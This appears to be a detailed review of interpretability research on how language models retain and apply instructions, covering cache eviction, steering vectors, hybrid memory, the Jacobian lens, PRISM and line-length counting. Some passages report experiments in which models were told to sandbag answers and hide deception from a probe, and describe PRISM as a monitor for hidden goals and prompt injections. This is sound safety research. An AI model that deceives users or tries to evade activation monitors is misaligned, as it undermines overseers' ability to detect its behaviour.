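These results narrow down where an instruction takes effect, but they don't show whether the model relies on a compact summary of the instruction or reads it repeatedly. The model chooses its one-token answer at the last prompt position, so the full block would impair it in the same way whether it condenses the instruction into a vector there or would keep rereading the instruction during a longer response. The two accounts make different predictions only in longer responses, where researchers can let the model process the whole prompt and then block its access to the instruction partway through the response.

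### Deleting part of the cache

Serving systems already do something similar to save memory. After the model has processed the prompt, they delete some entries from the key-value cache, chosen by a rule called an eviction policy. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five such policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They compressed only the part of the cache holding the instructions, then used a program to check which instructions the responses followed.

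Compression affected some instructions more than others. One of the policies, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few cache entries and the most recent ones. Under this policy, when prompts contained several instructions and little of the cache was missing, Llama almost always answered in the requested language. As compression increased, that instruction failed much faster than some others. A model can lose an instruction this way and produce a response that ignores it, without any error message.

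Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the uneven losses. Some instructions are more fragile because a few entries hold most of their meaning, even when the prompt contains no other instructions. Eviction policies also tend to delete more of one instruction than another when a prompt has several.

Changing the order of the instructions shows the second effect. The researchers wrote system prompts with two parts, a rule against revealing the prompt and an ordinary directive about the response. When the directive came second, the policies kept most of its entries, and models still followed it well even at high compression. When it came first, the policies deleted more of its entries, and models soon stopped following it.

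This is fairly direct evidence against a complete summary at the end of the prompt. When the directive came first, the model could access all of it while processing the rule that followed. If the rule's positions had absorbed the directive, their surviving entries should have preserved it, but they evidently hadn't absorbed enough to make up for the missing entries.

But the model doesn't need every entry either. Chen and colleagues found that models followed instructions considerably better when a small set of chosen tokens was protected, even with just as many entries deleted overall. K-Norm, the policy that treated the two parts most evenly, still did badly because it kept the wrong entries. An instruction may therefore depend on a few positions, such as the word that names the language. This would be more compact than the full text but less compact than a single vector for the whole request.

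### Added at every step or only once?

Stolfo and colleagues changed the model's behaviour with a vector, but Xu hardly did. This may be because Stolfo and colleagues added their vector at every step, while Xu inserted one only once. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) gives some support for this explanation. It tried to change the tense and aspect of verbs, and found that steering during generation consistently worked better than steering the prompt, which succeeded only when the task was to repeat a sentence.

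But other one-off changes have lasted. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, let a model process its prompt and then edited the keys and values at one position, in every layer:

$$K^* = K + c^k S^k, \qquad V^* = V + c^v S^v$$

Here $S^k$ and $S^v$ are average differences between prompts whose worked examples included reasoning and prompts whose examples gave only the answers. This edit alone increased Llama 3.1 8B's average response from 156 to 297 tokens, because the model now explained its steps. Every later token can attend to the edited entry, so a single edit remains available throughout the response.

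They also made vectors for five styles of reasoning and tried them on a model with 360 million parameters. About 95% of responses followed the "Step 1, Step 2" style, and 90% reasoned by analogy. Only 15% followed an unusual style with premises in square brackets. The sample was only 20 questions, and the text already written could have kept the style going. A model that has written "Step 1:" is likely to write "Step 2:" whether or not it can still read the edited entry.

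Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared adding a steering vector throughout the response with adding it only at the start, sometimes at the last prompt token alone. They tested four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and the format of a final answer to a maths problem. Steering only at the start often kept much of the effect and usually did less damage to the model's general abilities.

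The maths tasks are the closest to a terminal constraint, because the model reasons first and applies the format only at the end. The final answer had to be in a box in one version and in plain text in the other. Steering at the start still affected the answer's format long after the steering had stopped. The opening words explain this less easily than they explain a refusal, in which everything follows from "Sorry". But the vector might also have changed the style of the reasoning, which could then have changed the format. Zhu and Zhu say they can't tell from their experiments whether the effect persists in the model's hidden state or through the text it has written.

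Duration alone therefore doesn't explain the conflict. Strength matters too, and Zhu and Zhu show why with a calculation about a single attention head. Suppose researchers add $\lambda r$ at every position in a set $S$, and a later position gives each of these positions attention weight $\alpha_i$. If the weights themselves stay the same, the head's output changes by

$$\lambda \Big(\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\Big) W_V r$$

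where $W_V$ is the matrix that produces values. Adding $\beta r$ at only one position $j$ changes the output by $\beta \alpha_j W_V r$. The two changes are equal when

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i}{\alpha_j}$$

If 100 steered positions receive equal attention, a one-off change at one of them has to be 100 times as strong to match the effect of steering them all. Of the strengths tested in OLMo 3 7B, the one this formula predicts gave the closest match.

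Xu inserted activations at their natural strength. Belitsky and colleagues got their best results in one model by multiplying the change in values by about 6. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths of up to 50 in a Gemma model and 80 in a Llama model when steering only the last prompt token, but no more than 3 when steering every token. The number of tokens steered can't fully explain this difference, because the same study also used strengths of up to 50 and 80 when steering all the response tokens but not the prompt.

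The content a vector has to convey also matters. Politeness and refusal are general tendencies, and many different responses count as success. Xu's target was much narrower, the exact probabilities the model would give with a persona several sentences long. Zhu and Zhu's analysis suggests that longer prompts are harder to imitate. They proved that, under simplified conditions, changing one existing token can reproduce the effect of one added prompt token on an attention head. With more prompt tokens, the match holds for a smaller range of later activations, and in OLMo 3 7B the errors generally grew with the prompt's length.

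The conflict therefore looks smaller than it first appeared. A single strong enough vector can set a general tendency for a whole response, and a standard transformer can keep reading it from the cache. There is much less evidence that one vector can replace detailed instructions. In the vaccine request, one vector might hold a preference for lists or short sentences. Reading the prompt seems more reliable for the exact words "Ask your doctor.", though none of these experiments tests a vector made for a single closing sentence.

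### Models with a running memory

Hybrid models do have something like the compact summary of the first account, in the fixed-size recurrent state that they keep alongside the cache. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) gives Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super 120B-A12B as examples of large released hybrids. (The first number in each name is the total number of parameters in billions, and the second is the number active for each token.)

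Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what each kind of memory contributes. They had a model process a context, such as "Answer only in French", then erased either the key-value cache or the recurrent state and asked it a question in English. Other contexts described a persona, such as a pirate, or contained a small dictionary from which the model had to retrieve a value. The table gives the scores with only one kind of memory left.

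| Model | Language: state only | Language: cache only | Persona: state only | Persona: cache only | Dictionary: state only | Dictionary: cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70% | 1% | 49% | 14% | 0% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83% | 8% | 66% | 31% | 0% | 99% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 77% | 0% | 80% | 14% | 0% | 94% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 79% | 1% | 28% | 6% | 0% | 64% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 41% | 25% | 18% | 33% | 0% | 85% |

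With both memories intact, these models followed the language instruction at least 94% of the time. They kept most of that ability with only the recurrent state and almost none with only the cache, while the reverse was true for the dictionary. Persona instructions mostly followed the same pattern as language, but in the two larger Falcon models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, the cache was slightly or clearly better. The gap for language was also much narrower in the 34-billion model. The Falcon models run attention and recurrence side by side within each layer instead of alternating them, but the smallest Falcon shows the usual split, so the layout can't be the only reason for these differences.

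Erasing one memory puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, which could cause some of the failures. To avoid this, Afendulev and colleagues combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from a second. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen and the 3-billion Falcon, at least 99% of answers gave the value from the first context in the language of the second. In the 34-billion Falcon, only about 72% did, and all the errors were in the language.

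The cache does contain the instruction. When the 9-billion-parameter Qwen with only its cache was asked what language it should answer in, it named the right language 90% of the time, but in English. On ordinary questions it used the requested language only 1% of the time. This complicates the second account, because in this model being able to look up an instruction is not enough to make the model follow it. Reading the instruction's words back through attention may work only if something else has already put the model in the right mode.

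The recurrent state seems to preserve the gist of a text better than its wording. In one test, models were given lists of related words, such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", and asked whether "sleep" had been among them. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly said yes 87% of the time when it had only its recurrent state, compared with 10% for unrelated words. It never made this mistake when it had only its cache.

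Earlier work also found that exact recall in hybrids depends on attention. When Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention from three hybrids in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, the models could no longer retrieve an item from the text. Keeping only 15% of the attention heads preserved this ability almost completely.

The recurrent layers can still take part in recall by building the query that attention uses to search the cache, as *Who Asks, Who Answers* found. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen, transplanting the output of one block of linear-attention layers at the last prompt position made the model retrieve a different dictionary entry in up to 99% of cases. That block's recurrent state held information about which entry to look for. A hybrid model might handle a closing sentence in the same way, with the state indicating that the sentence is due and the cache supplying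 its words, but the experiment tested only dictionary look-ups.

The division is also not absolute. *The Key Handoff* (2026) examined hybrids with several recurrent layers after the last attention layer, and in four of them those late layers could retrieve a fact from their own memory. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that the number of associations a linear-attention model can recall grows roughly in proportion to the size of its state. Ordinary training didn't make such a model copy text reliably, but further training on copying enabled it to reproduce long passages. The zeros in the table may therefore result more from how hybrids learn to divide the work than from a hard limit on what a recurrent state can hold.

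A recurrent state also has to survive the writing of the response. In a simple version, the state $M$ after token $t$ is

$$M_t = a_t M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

where $k_t$ and $v_t$ are the key and value of the new token and $a_t$ is the factor that shrinks the old contents. If $a_t$ were always 0.99, an instruction's contribution would fall to about 62% after 48 tokens and 13% after 200. With a factor of 0.999, about 82% would remain after 200. Real models vary the factor from token to token, so they can protect some information for much longer. But Afendulev and colleagues stopped every response after at most 48 tokens, so their results show that the state can set a response's language at the start, not that it can maintain an instruction through a long one.

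## Is the instruction still visible partway through the response?

Once a model has written part of its response, the text reveals many of the instructions. A probe that detects "answer in French" halfway through a French response may only be detecting French. An instruction that should leave no trace in the text is a better test, because any sign of it in the activations must have come from the prompt.

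### Thinking about aquariums

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a test on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. One prompt told the model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Another told it to copy the sentence and not think about that word. Both prompts told the model to write nothing else, so the response should be the same either way.

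To detect the word, the researchers first needed a direction for it. They gave the model the request "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded the residual stream just before the response. From this they subtracted the average for other words, which left a concept vector $c$. At each token $t$ of the copied sentence, they then measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream $h_t$ and this vector:

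$$s_t = \frac{h_t \cdot c}{\lVert h_t \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The vectors for unrelated words gave a baseline.

In every model, the signal for the word was above baseline when the model was told to think about it, and stronger than when it was told not to. In most models, the signal stayed above baseline even when the model was told not to think about the word. It rose sharply at some tokens and not at others, with no obvious pattern.

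The difference between the two versions appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. The older Claude 3 models still represented the word above baseline in the last layer. Because that layer's output determines the next token, the researchers compare this to a "motor impulse", as if the model were close to saying the word. In the newer Opus 4.1, the signal had faded to baseline by the last layer, so it had practically no direct effect on the token the model was writing. Later positions could still read it from the middle layers' cache entries.

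Offering a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as the direct instruction. Statements that only mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", produced a much smaller difference or none, so the models were responding to more than positive or negative wording near the word.

The sentences were short, and the experiment doesn't show whether each position attended directly to "aquariums" in the prompt or got the word through earlier positions. The researchers suggest a simple mechanism in which the instruction marks some tokens as worth attending to and certain attention heads then read more from those tokens.

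### The same test on 14 open models

Other researchers repeated the experiment on 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 270 million to 235 billion parameters. They supplied the sentence themselves instead of letting the model write it, so the text was certain to match. They also used a stricter baseline, comparing each layer's average with the range of similarities found for unrelated words instead of with zero, as the original study had done.

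The effect appeared in all 14 models. Telling a model to think about a word raised the signal above the baseline, while telling it not to think about the word left the signal close to the baseline, though often slightly above it. The difference between the two instructions, relative to the variation between sentences, showed no clear trend with model size. The replicators therefore doubt that the effect depends on a model monitoring its own thoughts, which would be surprising in a model with 270 million parameters. They favour the attention mechanism that the original study suggested, although they didn't test it directly.

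The fading in the last layer was clearest in the two largest Qwen models, and none of the Tulu models showed it. The Qwen and Gemma models whose signal lasted to the last layer were still very likely to copy the sentence correctly, so whatever was left of the word there was too weak to interfere with the copying.

The replicators also tested whether models could suppress signs of deception in their activations when told to. They instructed Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to deliberately answer one set of questions wrong and hide this from the user, while a linear probe measured signs of deception. Some prompts also told the models to suppress those signs, and one of these explained that a researcher was reading the activations with such a probe. None of the added instructions made the probe noticeably less accurate, and the models still chose wrong answers at least 88% of the time. An instruction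 can change how strongly a model represents a word unrelated to its task, but in this test it could not remove a signal connected to what the model was doing.

### The Jacobian lens

A concept vector can detect only a word that researchers chose beforehand. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which produces a ranked list of words for any activation. They applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than most of the models in the experiments on planning and steering.

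The lens measures what an activation tends to make the model say. If the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes slightly, the final layer's stream changes too, both at that position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes how. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 passages of text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

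To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last step, which turns a vector into a probability for each token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the token scores, and norm rescales the vector. The words at the top of the list are those the activation makes more likely on average, either immediately or later in the text. Since the average includes later positions, the list can contain a word the model is not about to write.

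The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and some make no sense even in the middle ones. The directions it finds account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can describe.

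### Holding a concept while writing something else

In one example, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" across a range of layers. Other layers gave "fruit", "thinking" and "imagine". The lens switched to "edly", the token the model wrote next, only in the last few layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" at the same token, then "seven" in later layers.

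These concepts almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt didn't mention them. Naming a concept, with no instruction attached, made it appear almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept had about the same effect as only naming it. Describing the concept as irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often.

These results change the interpretation of the aquarium experiment, whose control prompts showed that positive and negative mentions have similar effects, but not that those effects are small. The model may mostly carry the topic of an instruction into the response, rather than the instruction itself. If the lens showed "comma" halfway through the vaccine response, we still wouldn't know whether the model was avoiding commas. Stolfo and colleagues ran into the same problem when a vector from prompts that banned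 a word made the model use that word more.

Some evidence suggests that the activations also distinguish a ban from a request. Gurnee and colleagues told the model either to think or not to think about each of 40 concepts. The concept reached the top five words in nearly every trial of both kinds. But under the ban, words beginning with "fail" also reached the top five in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, while neither appeared under the request. In the base version of the model, before its training as an assistant, the figures under the ban were 17% and 30%. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the trained model registers its failure to suppress the thought, but they say the words might instead be a reaction to the ban itself. Either explanation requires something about the ban to persist while the model copies the sentence.

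The vaccine request has three constraints, so it also matters whether a model can represent several things at once. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals, the two topics often appeared at the same token. At tokens where one topic was present, the other was also present 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if neither affected the other. A topic and a sum interfered with each other. They shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with an expected 29%, and the answer to the sum appeared somewhere in the response in 72% of trials instead of 95%. Unlike the two topics, the sum required work during the copying. A ban on commas may be closer to a topic, and a running count of bullet points closer to the sum, though the experiment tested neither.

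### Does the visible concept affect the response?

To find out what a concept in the lens does, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for another. They measured how much of each word's direction was present in an activation, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

After the first line of a rhyming couplet, "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended with "morning light". The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, so this example shows both forward and backward planning. It also shows that a specific word was in place before the line began, as "rabbit" was in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

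However, a visible concept doesn't always affect the model's task. Sonnet 4.5 read passages in languages such as Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the model had to do next. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when its task was to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. This pattern held across eight passages. The model evidently used another representation of the language to write, which the swap did not change.

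An instruction can also change the label without changing the model's underlying representation. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. "Python" then became more prominent in the lens. But a probe trained to distinguish real Python from other code, with the lens directions removed, stayed close to its normal value, whereas real Python code moved it by several standard deviations. They found the same pattern for verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters.

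The visible concept does seem to matter when the model has to avoid a word. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model sentences that implied a country without naming it, such as one about a trip that included croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier middle layers hardly affected the model when it had to name the implied country. When it had to name a different one, the removal made it about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. Removing the direction for another country had a much smaller effect.

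So a model may need to represent a forbidden thing to avoid it. If that also applies to punctuation, a strong signal for commas in the vaccine response could be part of how the model obeys the ban, rather than a sign that the ban is failing. The experiment tested only one-off answers, though, not long texts in which a ban applies to every token.

### Is the content sustained?

The word "workspace" in the title of Gurnee and colleagues' paper comes from a theory of how the brain works. According to this theory, most brain processing is automatic and separate, and a person is conscious of the small amount of information that becomes available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the brain version of the theory, responded to the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They accept many of the parallels but point to a difference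 that matters for instructions. In the brain, loops of connections keep a selected piece of information active over time. A transformer largely lacks such loops, because information moves only upwards through the layers at each token.

They suggest two partial substitutes. The layers carry out a series of steps, so depth can partly substitute for time. The model also processes one token after another, so what it represents at one token can influence what it represents at later ones. Neither keeps a fixed thought active as the brain does. Gurnee and colleagues make a related point, that attention removes the model's need to maintain information.

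In their measurements, the top word in the lens in the middle layers remains the top word at nearby tokens more often than chance would predict, but new material can quickly displace it. Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of 80 words and counted how many of the words read so far were among the top 25 in any of the middle layers. When the words were unrelated, only about six were in the top 25 at a time, however many the model had read. When the list consisted of blocks of related words, such as animals and then colours, each topic stayed visible throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the start of the next. The old words disappeared because the topic changed, not because of the number of tokens that had passed.

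A word that no longer appears in the lens is still in the cache, however, so the model may be able to retrieve it later. The model could therefore still have the instruction even if the lens didn't show "Ask your doctor." at the third bullet point.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed a test of whether Claude needs the J-space to connect things across a delay, similar to experiments in which an animal learns to link two events separated by a gap. In each sequence, the first word determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words between them. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space content made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

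The result suggests that this content helps with delayed requirements, but it doesn't show that the model keeps "violin" active throughout the gap. The model may need the J-space only at the end, to retrieve the first word. Removing the content only at the distracting words would help distinguish these explanations.

A model also has less need to hold information internally once it has written it down. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the strongest J-space content damaged mathematical reasoning much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Most instructions about form don't appear in the response unless the model restates them while reasoning.

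### From activations to sentences

A list of single words can't express an instruction such as "use no commas". Several recent systems therefore train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary sentences. According to *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), LatentQA answers questions about an activation and can recover parts of a hidden system prompt, and Activation Oracles extend this approach with more varied training. Natural Language Autoencoders use two models, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. These systems can express more than the Jacobian lens, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they are more likely to make things up. For example, an autoencoder's two models train together, so the second may learn to extract useful information from a false description.

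PRISM, which Gressel and colleagues built, has a narrower task. It uses activations from a response to list the instructions that the prompt contained. The main experiments use Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. PRISM receives only the residual stream at layer 16 for the last 128 tokens of the response, without the prompt, the response text or any question. A learned matrix converts each of the 128 vectors so that the model can take it as input like a token. A copy of Qwen3.5-9B with some small trained additions then writes the instructions as a bulleted list.

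Two scores measure the quality of a list. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of instructions in the prompt and $\hat{\mathcal{I}}$ is PRISM's list, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of instructions in } \mathcal{I} \text{ that the list contains}}{|\mathcal{I}|}$$

$$\text{hallucination} = \frac{\text{number of items in } \hat{\mathcal{I}} \text{ without support}}{|\hat{\mathcal{I}}|}$$

Another language model decides what counts as a match, using instructions that the researchers adjusted to bring its decisions closer to those of human judges. An item is supported if it matches anything in the prompt or the response. This rule is lenient, and Gressel and colleagues note that it may count a plausible guess that PRISM made from the response as supported.

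PRISM was trained on about 280,000 prompts and responses. It first learned to reproduce lists of instructions that Qwen3.5-9B had extracted from the prompts. People checked 180 items from these lists and judged 176 correct. During reinforcement learning, PRISM then wrote six lists for each example. It was rewarded for higher coverage and penalized for unsupported items and for lists that were much too long or too short. This stage raised coverage from 0.691 to 0.767.

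The test set had 1,000 new prompts of four kinds. Some were ordinary requests, and some set a role, style or format. Others gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering users towards a product. The rest contained a prompt injection, an instruction planted in a document or email that the model has to process. For comparison, GPT-5.5, a general-purpose OpenAI model, read the text of each response and tried to list the instructions behind it.

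| Kind of prompt | GPT-5.5, response text only | PRISM | PRISM, attention to prompt blocked | PRISM, user's prompt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 0.919 | 0.977 | 0.930 | 0.834 |
| Role, style or format | 0.444 | 0.761 | 0.481 | 0.322 |
| Hidden goal | 0.461 | 0.646 | 0.328 | 0.227 |
| Prompt injection | 0.536 | 0.685 | 0.412 | 0.387 |
| Average | 0.590 | 0.767 | 0.538 | 0.443 |

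The response to an ordinary request reveals nearly all of the request. For example, an explanation of vaccines shows that someone asked for one. PRISM outperformed GPT-5.5 most on roles, styles and formats, the instructions most like the constraints in the vaccine request. PRISM recovered about three-quarters of these, while GPT-5.5 recovered fewer than half from the text. PRISM's hallucination rate was low, averaging 0.020.

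The comparison with GPT-5.5 isn't entirely fair as a test of what can be read from the text alone, because PRISM was trained on a huge number of lists written in the same style as the test labels. A model trained on the same lists, but given only the response text, would be a better baseline and might narrow the gap. However, GPT-5.5 is much more capable than a model with 9 billion parameters, so it is not a weak baseline.

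### How much of the signal comes from the response?

Gressel and colleagues tested more directly where PRISM's information comes from. They left the text of each response unchanged but recomputed its activations while preventing the response positions from attending to the prompt. Average coverage fell from 0.767 to 0.538. Part of the signal therefore depends on access to the prompt, but PRISM could still recover much of it from traces the instructions had left in the text.

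In a second test, Gressel and colleagues replaced the user's prompt with a neutral placeholder and kept the system prompt and the response. Coverage fell further, to 0.443. But neither test exactly separates the signal that comes from the prompt from the signal that comes from the response. PRISM was not trained on activations like these, which may explain some of the drop. The researchers therefore treat both as tests of robustness.

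The first test might also understate the role of the prompt, because Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid model. If the block applied only to ordinary attention, the response positions could still have received information about the prompt through the recurrent state. Repeating the block on Gemma 2 9B, a standard transformer, would avoid this problem. PRISM also works on that model, with an average coverage of 0.709.

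PRISM's performance at different points in the response is more informative about instructions that the model must follow late in the response. Gressel and colleagues moved the 128-token window through the responses and measured coverage at each stage.

| Tokens of the response | Number of responses | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–128 | 1,000 | 0.794 |
| 129–256 | 881 | 0.710 |
| 257–384 | 717 | 0.691 |
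| 513–640 | 370 | 0.686 |
| 897–1,024 | 182 | 0.664 |

Coverage drops after the first window and then changes little. PRISM still recovered about two-thirds of the instructions 900 tokens into a response, a much greater distance than in the experiments on rhymes or on copying a sentence. But the later rows include only responses long enough to reach that point, so the rows cover different sets of prompts. They also don't separate what comes from the prompt from what comes from the response. The response so far could account for much of the stable coverage, because 800 tokens in a consistent style provide plenty of evidence of that style.

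PRISM's windows are also long, at 128 tokens. When it received only the last 16, its coverage fell from 0.767 to 0.528, so the information is spread across many positions or is stronger at some than at others, as the aquarium signal was. The information is also easiest to read in the middle of the network. In a comparison of nine layers with a simpler version of PRISM, coverage rose from 0.133 at layer 2 to 0.654 at layer 16, then fell to 0.487 at layer 31. The concepts that Gurnee and colleagues found also appeared in the middle layers, and the next token replaced them near the end of the network.

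An instruction about the closing sentence needs a different test from PRISM's main one, because the last 128 tokens of the vaccine response would include "Ask your doctor." and a reader could infer the instruction from the text. A better test would take a window from the second or third bullet point, block attention to the prompt in one version, and score only the closing instruction. If the normal version yielded the exact sentence and the blocked one didn't, that would show that response positions pick up the instruction from the prompt well before the model has to follow it. PRISM's averages can't show whether this happens, because its four kinds of prompt don't separate constraints by when they apply.

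### Present in the activations, but in force?

Gressel and colleagues want to monitor which instructions guide a model, especially when some come from an attacker. PRISM helps because it can reveal an instruction that does not show in the response. On the items that stated a hidden goal, its coverage was 0.844, compared with 0.556 for GPT-5.5 given only the text. For planted instructions, coverage was 0.676 with PRISM and 0.536 with GPT-5.5.

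But Qwen3.5-9B extracted PRISM's labels before the response existed, so they record what the prompt asked for and not which instructions the model followed, ignored or refused. Gressel and colleagues did choose hidden goals and injections that the model obeyed, but a response to a prompt with six instructions may still have followed only four, and PRISM would get full marks for listing all six.

In two further tests, PRISM recovered many instructions that the model did not follow. Qwen3.5-9B complied with none of 1,500 harmful requests from a collection called WildJailbreak, yet PRISM recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions from the activations of the model's responses. On another collection, DeceptionBench, the model complied in 9 of 300 cases, and PRISM recovered 87.1% of the instructions. This is not a fault in the method, because a model has to represent a request to some extent to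 refuse it. But an instruction on PRISM's list may have had the opposite effect to the one its author wanted.

Gressel and colleagues propose labelling each instruction by whether the model followed it. A version of PRISM trained on those labels might learn to distinguish instructions the model is following from ones it has rejected, but it could also learn to judge this from the text. To show that the recovered instruction shaped the response, researchers would still need to change it in the activations, for example by replacing a ban on commas with a ban on semicolons, and check whether the rest of the response changed to match.

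## How does a model know how far it has got?

Suppose a model has been told to write five bullet points and then "Ask your doctor," and it has just finished a bullet point about vaccines. It should write another bullet point if that was the fourth, but "Ask your doctor" if it was the fifth. The instruction is the same in both cases, so the model also needs a measure of how many bullet points it has written and some way to compare that number with five.

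A model could count the bullet points again each time by attending to the markers already in the response. Or it could keep a running count, storing "three" at the third bullet point, then reading that at the fourth and adding one.

A single attention head can recount bullet points in a simple way. Suppose it gives equal weight to every bullet marker and to one fixed token, such as the first token of the prompt. After $n$ bullet points, the fixed token's weight is $1/(n+1)$, which is 1/5 after four and 1/6 after five. Between 50 and 51 bullet points, the weight changes only from 1/51 to 1/52, a difference nearly 90 times smaller. This count therefore gets less reliable as it grows.

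Carrying a count has a different limit in a standard transformer. Each position can use only what earlier positions computed in lower layers, so each update takes at least one layer. A model with 32 layers could add one at most about 32 times. Writing the number down avoids this limit. In a numbered list, the token "4" puts the count into the text, so the next position can use it from the bottom layer.

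### Counting characters in a line

Line breaking is the best-understood example of a model tracking its progress. Emails, source code and old documents often have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model continuing such a text has to break lines in the right places. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones for widths from 15 to 150 characters. The text never stated the width, but by the third line the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

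In the main example, the line width is 50 characters, the current line has reached 42, and the likely next word is "aluminum." With its space and full stop, the word needs ten characters but only eight remain, so the model predicts a line break with a probability of 0.79. None of these character counts is in the input, because the model receives tokens rather than letters.

The researchers found ten features that track the number of characters so far. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, so the pattern of active features indicates the count. The ranges widen as the count grows. The average activations for the 150 possible counts form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. Probes trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of about five characters.

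A curve has two advantages over a straight line. It keeps neighbouring counts apart without needing very long vectors for high counts, and a matrix can rotate it, which is how the model compares the count with the width.

The character count comes from several attention heads in the first two layers. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then shifts its attention to more recent tokens. This shift gives a rough count of the tokens in the line, which the head in effect multiplies by about four characters per token and then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Because the heads shift at different points, the sum of their outputs is more precise than any single output. The second layer refines the first layer's estimate.

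At each position, the model works out a new count from the tokens since the last line break rather than adding to a running total word by word.

### Comparing the count with the width

The model represents the width at the line breaks themselves, where other features indicate the length of the line that has just ended. Let $c_i$ be the vector for a count of $i$ characters and $w_k$ the vector for a width of $k$. An attention head compares them with its query and key matrices:

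$$\text{score}(i,k) \propto (W_Q\, c_i) \cdot (W_K\, w_k)$$

The matrices rotate the two curves so that this score is highest when $k$ is slightly larger than $i$. The head therefore attends most strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

The model uses several such heads, which respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line. One head's output would be similar with 5 characters left and with 17, but the heads' combined output distinguishes these cases.

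The model accounts for the length of the next word late in the network, when it already represents "aluminum" as the likely next word. The directions for the word's length and the space remaining are almost at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary scored 0.91 at identifying line breaks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some features promote a line break only when the likely next word is too long, and others suppress it when the word just fits.

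### What happened when researchers changed the count

Removing the character-count dimensions from one early layer made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. They changed only the six dimensions of the curve, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, and this was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The model therefore uses this count, although they tested the replacement on only one example.

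They also disrupted the model's prediction by inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text. In records of changes to source code, these symbols mark a point where a new count might begin, and inserting them drew some of the heads' attention away from the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few with the largest effect were mainly code symbols, and pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to change the prediction more. This fits with recounting, since the estimate depends on where the heads attend in the visible text.

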